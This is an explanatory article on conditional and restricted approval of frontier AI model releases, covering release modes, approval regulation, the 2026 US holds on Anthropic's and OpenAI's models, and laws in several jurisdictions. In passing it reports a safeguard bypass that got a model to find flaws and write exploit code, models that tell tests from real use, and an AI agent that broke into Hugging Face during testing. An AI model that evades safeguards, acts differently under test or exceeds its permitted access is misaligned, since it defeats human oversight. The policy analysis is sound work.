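# Conditional and restricted approval of frontier AI model releases

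## What a conditional approval is

A conditional approval is permission to release an artificial intelligence (AI) model under certain conditions. These can limit who may use the model, what they may use it for, or how long the permission lasts, or they can require the developer to keep providing certain evidence about the model's safety. If a condition is no longer met, the permission narrows or ends. The approver can be a government agency or the developer's own management. Medicines regulators have long given conditional approvals, but the practice is newer and less settled in AI. In 2026, the US government held back two model releases, and Anthropic, an American developer, sold its most capable public model with some of its abilities blocked.

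A restricted release is one with limits on users, uses, functions, quantity or time. Anyone evaluating one has to ask whether the restrictions prevent the harm they target and whether the restricted model can still do the job that justified releasing it.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can write, program and answer questions across many subjects) at or near the highest capability yet reached. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" in much the same sense. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is an example.

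Releasing a model means making it available outside its developer. Anthropic released Fable 5 as a hosted model. It runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

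A dual-use capability is an ability that can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both engineers who want to fix them and intruders who want to exploit them.

Developers try to prevent harmful uses with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company trains its biology classifier on written rules that separate permitted from blocked content. If a question about virology, for example, triggers the classifier, the system passes the request to a fallback model, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, rather than simply refusing. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that users see a notice when the switch happens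 and a label showing which model answered. Requests for offensive hacking techniques go to a different model, Opus 4.8. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so material the user never typed can trigger a block.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through. A blocked harmless request is called a false positive. The day after Fable 5's launch, a writer for a technology newsletter asked "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets harmful requests past its safeguards. For example, someone who wants help growing a dangerous pathogen might present each step as routine vaccine research, so that no single request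 looks alarming.

### The answers an approver can give

A regulator's simplest response to an application is to refuse it. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), rejected the application to sell thalidomide, a drug that later turned out to cause birth defects. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, retells the case. The opposite response is ordinary approval, which the US Federal Aviation Administration gives when it certifies a type of aircraft as safe to fly.

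An approver can also approve a release but limit its use. For example, a prescription medicine is on the market, but patients can get it only through a licensed prescriber. Fable 5 fits this category because anyone can subscribe to it, but its classifiers block some subjects.

Provisional approval lets a product out before the evidence is complete and requires the rest later. A regulator may allow a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, and order further trials to find out whether patients live longer. How well this works depends on whether companies do the follow-up. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

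Staged approval widens access in steps, with a decision at each one. A new drug goes first to healthy volunteers to check for basic toxicity, then to patients in trials of safety and effectiveness, and only then to pharmacies. Anthropic followed a similar order when it gave Mythos Preview to a small number of vetted partners before offering Fable 5, a later model of the same class, to the public.

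An approver can combine these answers. A staged release usually limits use at every stage, and a provisional one may limit use until the results of the missing trial are in. Whichever combination it picks, the approver needs to settle what happens if nobody takes further action, because a limit on use stays in force until someone lifts it, while a provisional permission with no expiry date becomes permanent by default.

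### Hosted models and published weights

All of these answers except refusal assume that the approver can still control the product after approving it. For AI, that depends on how the model is released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. For conditions, the important distinction is between API access and downloadable release.

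*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a developer has while it hosts a model: it can monitor use, cap the number of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into an autonomous program and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

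*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases, one hosted and one with published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were already running their own copies and downloading the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. A developer can release classifiers alongside published weights, but the paper notes that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

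Hosting platforms can delete their copies of a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but not to a determined actor who finds or keeps a copy elsewhere. Licence terms still formally apply, and those for Meta's Llama models are restrictive, but nobody can centrally monitor whether users comply.

Safeguards built into the model itself do remain after publication. The most promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Filtering has worked for knowledge relevant to biological weapons in some experiments but failed in an attempt on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering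 can help at all where harmful and useful skills are closely linked, such as attack and defence in computer security. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes another approach, encrypting a model's parameters so that only holders of a key can modify it, and calls such methods early-stage.

An approver who permits publication of the weights is therefore, in practice, giving something close to unconditional approval. Conditions can govern what the developer does before publication, such as which tests it runs and what it removes, but few can govern what happens afterward. One option is to host the model first, which produces evidence while access can still be withdrawn. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a sequence in which the developer gives access to a few selected companies, then to a wider public, and releases the weights only if it is by then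 confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

Publishing a model's weights can still be worthwhile. It lets people run the model privately on their own machines, adapt it to languages that large firms neglect, and examine it independently. Bengio and colleagues say these benefits may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Conditions on a hosted model depend on the developer's security as well as its good faith, because a thief who copies the weights escapes the conditions as completely as someone who downloads published weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

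### Approval regulation

Medicines regulators have the best-developed system for giving conditional permissions, and public figures keep proposing it for AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton did so in October 2026, as Shibu reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, call the general form of this system approval regulation. By their definition, a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, usually selling it, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step.

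Approval regulation requires both experiments and a regulator with the power to refuse entry. A rule that makes firms test and report but gives the regulator no power to refuse, such as US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, is not approval regulation. Neither is a barrier to entry that isn't based on experiments. The two requirements reinforce each other. The regulator can dictate how the firm runs its tests because the firm needs the licence, and the firm tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself. A company that expects to release more products also has reason to maintain a good reputation with the regulator.

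A firm tests a drug first in animals and then in human trials that the regulator can follow almost as they happen. The firm then submits a very large file of results, which the regulator uses to decide whether to approve the drug. After approval, the regulator can still order new trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

*Certified Safe* outlines an equivalent for AI, modelled mainly on aircraft certification. Before a large training run, the developer would need an authorisation covering the model's details, a timeline and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the experiments succeeded, the developer would receive a "deployment card" stating the conditions of legal use. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives a reason for requiring authorisation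 before training: a licence that covers only deployment does nothing about a model that a rival state steals from a poorly secured data centre during training.

Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful, and their doubts are relevant to any conditional approval, whether or not a regulator like the FDA backs it.

Unlike an approved drug, whose molecule is the same for every patient, an AI model can change after approval. Developers retrain it, customers adapt it, and other firms build it into software that lets it use tools and act on its own, any of which can alter the risk. It is unclear how much change makes a new product that needs a new approval, or how far evidence about one version applies to the next. The second uncertainty makes it harder to pool data, which drug monitoring depends on. The firm that deploys a model may also not be the firm that built it, and may lack the information to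 test it properly. An approval can partly address the problem of changing models by naming an exact version together with its classifiers and tools, but the decision must then be reopened whenever one of them changes.

Unknown harms are harder to deal with. Toxicologists know that drugs can damage the liver and how to measure the damage, and trials are large enough to estimate its probability. For frontier AI, nobody can yet assign reliable probabilities to the harms people have imagined, and there may be others that no one has imagined. The main way to look for these harms is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also worried that a model might behave well under test and differently in use. Bengio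 and colleagues have since reported that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, which supports that worry. A condition based on test results can therefore miss harms that nobody thought to test for, as well as harms that the model did not show during testing.

A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a model may harm people who never used it, including in countries that never approved it. An AI laboratory can also move to wherever the rules are lightest. Unlike a failed drug, a model that is never released is still a hazard if someone steals it. Common rules between countries therefore matter more for AI than for medicine. Enforcement is a related weakness, because a regulator has to know that a model exists before it can demand tests, though the enormous computing power used in frontier training may reveal the developers.

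Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-defined, measurable risks the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI, but they do not call it impossible. The FDA's powers grew over decades. The 1906 US drug law let the government remove products but not block new ones, and proof that a drug works became compulsory only in 1962. *Certified Safe* adds reasons for optimism, including that few firms can afford to build frontier models, so a regulator would have few to examine. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning gradually is a problem with AI because the worst harms might be hard to recover from.

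### When the benefit and the danger are the same ability

Better tests and firmer enforcement would still leave the difficulty that the same capability can be useful for both medicine and weapons. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why it blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. The company's assessment was that the model could help a researcher develop a treatment but could also significantly help someone build a biological weapon.

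Anthropic also says that biology and medicine are where AI has its greatest opportunity to do good. Yet even after narrowing the block in August 2026, it described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The same tension exists in computer security. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the hacking ability that led Anthropic to keep an earlier model from the public, but defenders want that ability so they can find flaws before attackers do. The capability that makes a model worth releasing may also make it dangerous, so a condition that removes the danger can also remove the reason for the release.

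## How the US government held back two releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government held back Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Earlier that month President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary procedure for reviewing frontier models before release. The procedure was unfinished when officials intervened, so neither case followed it.

### The order of 2 June

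Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Most of the order is about defending computer systems, but one section gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials and using classified tests. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only where they think it appropriate.

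Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Under another section, the Department of Homeland Security is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

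Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. If those partners then have the model to themselves for a while, the public could wait much longer than 30 days. A May draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

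By its own terms, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but the procedure does not include the power to refuse approval, which Carpenter and Ezell consider essential to approval regulation. *License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the administration presented the framework as a balance between American leadership in AI and growing worries about cybersecurity.

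The government already tested some models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic had worked with it on pre-release tests for nearly two years, and in May the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's testing unit was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

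### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had strict classifiers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive computer security. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour rather than a single one.

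At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department had used export controls, which normally govern what may go to foreign countries and people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of such controls on frontier AI in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

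Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5, although they were using it for the kind of defensive work that the executive order was meant to encourage.

The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later said the directive stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

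Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the hacking ability that set Mythos 5 apart.

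If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker, who could have used another model. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the vulnerabilities in the report, so they do not by themselves show that the same technique would have failed on harder ones. Anthropic's description also changed somewhat. On 12 June it described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. Most of what is publicly known about the government's concern comes from Anthropic, which objected to it.

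Anthropic complied with the directive but argued that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new frontier releases. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent and fair process, set out in statute and based on technical facts. It said the process used here did not meet those criteria.

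Some outside critics were harsher. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary form of licensing applied after release, and suspected that the real motive was the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that the Defense Department had been trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk" in that dispute. The article is strongly critical of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

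On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because the government could limit who used it. Anthropic was still negotiating to extend access to more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report, although Anthropic regarded that behaviour as routine defensive work. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

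Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help them test.
- It would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it built in response.
- It would set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
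- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic presented these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, not as the government's conditions for lifting the controls. In its announcement, it gave no expiry date for the permission and named no event that would bring the controls back. Anthropic also started a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale of their severity.

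### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government approved Mythos 5 for some organisations, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a series of three models of which Sol was the most capable. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and at their request it began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. The partners used the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" in a public post and said the company had been planning an open launch.

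It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, described them as entities that the federal government had vetted. A developer needs to know whether it has agreed to let the government reject customers or only to tell the government who they are, which gives the government much less control.

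OpenAI did not think Sol had reached the highest danger level on the company's scale. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete attack without help. OpenAI still strengthened its safeguards, because benchmarks cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. Classifiers checked answers as the model produced them, and in higher-risk cases the system could pause while a larger model reviewed the conversation. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Human experts continued to attack the safeguards during the preview.

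OpenAI said the preview was meant to show whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. The company asked partners to report unnecessary blocks and delays so that it could reduce them before the wider release. A preview can produce useful evidence of these problems, but a small group of invited organisations may not run into the same ones as the general public.

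OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said that government control over access should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and defenders who needed them. It agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

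### The two procedures compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Commerce Department, by a binding directive | OpenAI, at the government's request; the administration then cleared the wider release |
| Stated standard | National security, with no specific details in the letter | No published standard |
| Evidence | A report by Amazon researchers before the directive; CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards afterwards | OpenAI's briefing on the models' capabilities, its own tests and further testing during the preview |
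| Time | 14 days until some US organisations could use Mythos 5; 18 days until the controls on Fable 5 ended | 13 days from preview to general release |
| What users lost | All access at first; later, some routine coding requests | Access for everyone outside the partner group |
| Appeal | Anthropic describes none; it complied and negotiated | OpenAI describes none; it could in principle have declined the request |

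Both episodes were shorter than the 30 days in the executive order, but they differed from its procedure in other ways. The Commerce Department sent the directive of 12 June, although under the order the director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, and Commerce is only one of the bodies that the framework's designers consult.

The order's threshold is also based on how well a model can hack, whereas the dispute over Fable 5 was about how well its safeguards held. A model's capability doesn't determine how strong its safeguards are, so a capability test alone would not have settled whether Fable 5 was safe to sell. Anthropic's promise to let officials test safeguards as well as models partly fills this gap.

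The directive's restriction did not fit the reported problem very well either. A US citizen could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreigner, and Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to a model whose safeguards the company was trying to repair. The limit on GPT-5.6 was easier to carry out because OpenAI knew who its partners were. It also let some organisations use the model for defensive work throughout, though others had to wait, as OpenAI said.

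It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's cooperation was really voluntary. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing and Altman's evident reluctance fit that argument but don't prove it. They also fit OpenAI's own explanation that cooperating was the quickest route to a full release. Both explanations could be true, because OpenAI may have reached that conclusion after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

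Neither company described a formal way to challenge the decision. The executive order would not have helped them, since it states that it creates no legal right that anyone can enforce against the government. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

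### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini, who reported on the meeting for Fortune, was less certain that the text was final, because her sources described the meeting as a review of the current draft.

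The White House decided not to publish its AI framework. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The executive order makes the tests classified, but not the framework. The administration also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). A White House official explained that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

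Critics with different political outlooks objected. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and said the most important technology in the world could not have secret, voluntary rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covered, what criteria officials would apply or who the trusted partners were. The Center for American Progress was more worried about favouritism. It gave the hypothetical example of an administration secretly granting one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. Nobody outside the process could rule this out by reading the rules.

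Some secrecy is defensible, because a published test of hacking ability could give attackers useful information, and developers might train their models to do well on it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, and suggests combining secret tests with a public measure of computing power or capability that tells developers whether they face review. This would protect the tests without hiding who is subject to them or what happens next. Withholding the procedure itself, including how officials choose the trusted partners, is harder to defend. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify.

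A few details did become public. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, so it does not address the problem of published weights. Companies were also cooperating before the framework was complete. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

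The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. By then, several senators had written to the administration asking for information.

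Meanwhile, the administration put more public emphasis on a separate accord, which six technology companies signed in late September. They agreed to internal checks, outside audits and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring external auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps concern how companies supervise themselves, not how the government decides whether a particular model may be released.

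### The testing centre

CAISI is the obvious body to provide the evidence for such decisions, but in June officials told it to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing them.

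The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its director lost the job in April, days after being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. As of 8 November, the head of its parent institute was filling in as director. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

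CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. On 12 October, The Information reported, in a story carried by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

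Critics fear that officials might soften or suppress test results to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which would let it test more. Both are possible, but published results would let outsiders see whether political pressure had affected its work. The favourable finding on Fable 5's safeguards, for example, appeared in an announcement by Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it.

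## Who has the power to set conditions

No US statute gives an agency a general power to approve or refuse the release of an AI model. The Commerce Department used export controls, which exist for a different purpose, to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. China requires clearance before a company opens a general chatbot to the public. The European Union can restrict a model that is already on the market, and California can seek fines from a developer that breaks its own published safety plan, but neither has to approve a release beforehand. In the United States and Europe, developers therefore still decide most releases themselves.

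### Export controls and other existing US powers

The Export Administration Regulations mainly govern goods, software and data that have both civilian and military uses. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while Executive Order 14110 was in force, explains how they work. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, either to any country or to certain ones. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so the rules can apply when a company shows such items to its own foreign employees. In some cases the department can also notify a single company in writing that a particular action needs a licence.

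These powers are poorly suited to domestic releases. They distinguish foreigners from Americans, but a condition on a risky model usually has to distinguish vetted users from unvetted ones, or harmless requests from dangerous ones. They also generally exempt software that its owner has released to the public without restricting redistribution. The department can therefore restrict a hosted model, but it generally cannot stop a developer from publishing weights.

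The memorandum rates the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, as the most promising existing authority. President Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers report the results of safety tests. In theory, the president could also use the act to allocate scarce computer chips only to developers that met licensing requirements. The memorandum considers this unlikely and says it would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law. It also notes that the act was due to expire in September 2025. Its short answer is that the executive could not build a full licensing system from existing laws.

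### China and the European Union

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The requirement covers most general chatbots in practice. TC260-003, a Chinese standards committee's 2024 guidance on the assessment, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

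The Chinese system is the clearest existing example of approval before release, but it mostly targets dangers other than hacking or weapons. The first risk listed in its guidance is content that violates "core socialist values". The measures also don't cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering a service to the public in mainland China.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches the computing threshold at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need permission to release the model.

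Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission intervene later. It can ask the developer to take safety measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, these fines start in August 2026. During talks with the Commission, a developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and then close the matter. This would be much like a conditional approval, except that the model could already be on sale.

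### State laws and developers' own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing it, describes the law's approach in its title: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law gives the state no power to hold a model back.

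New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has followed with SB 315, which the Carnegie report counts among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. None of the three states requires developers to get its approval before releasing a model.

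SB 53 makes a developer's framework partly enforceable, because breaking it can lead to a penalty. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Purely voluntary policies are even easier to change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

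The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as computer security. If the capability is "Critical", it also requires them during development. An internal group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. OpenAI may adjust the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

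These policies require approval before release, which no American statute does. However, the company that approves a model also sells it, and both companies have reserved the right to relax their rules under competitive pressure, when outsiders would most want the rules to hold.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the government a clearer role, but none had become law by early December 2026. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July.

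According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation and give it access to their unredacted records. It would assess whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Restricting a model's release might not improve this balance, because a restriction can reduce the benefits as well as the risk.

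The verifier would not approve releases, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

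A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The secretary could restrict a model without suspending it, for example by letting only vetted users keep access, so an order could work as a conditional approval.

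Under these rules, the dispute over Fable 5 might have gone differently. The bill counts help with cyber weapons only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", so Anthropic could have defended itself legally by citing its finding that weaker models reproduced the same exploit. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they might still be able to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as national security.

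Some supporters think the bill would allow the government to act only when it is too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order developers to limit or shut down their AI systems after certain incidents, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to do so. The triggers include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for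 sharing AI models.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover internal use.

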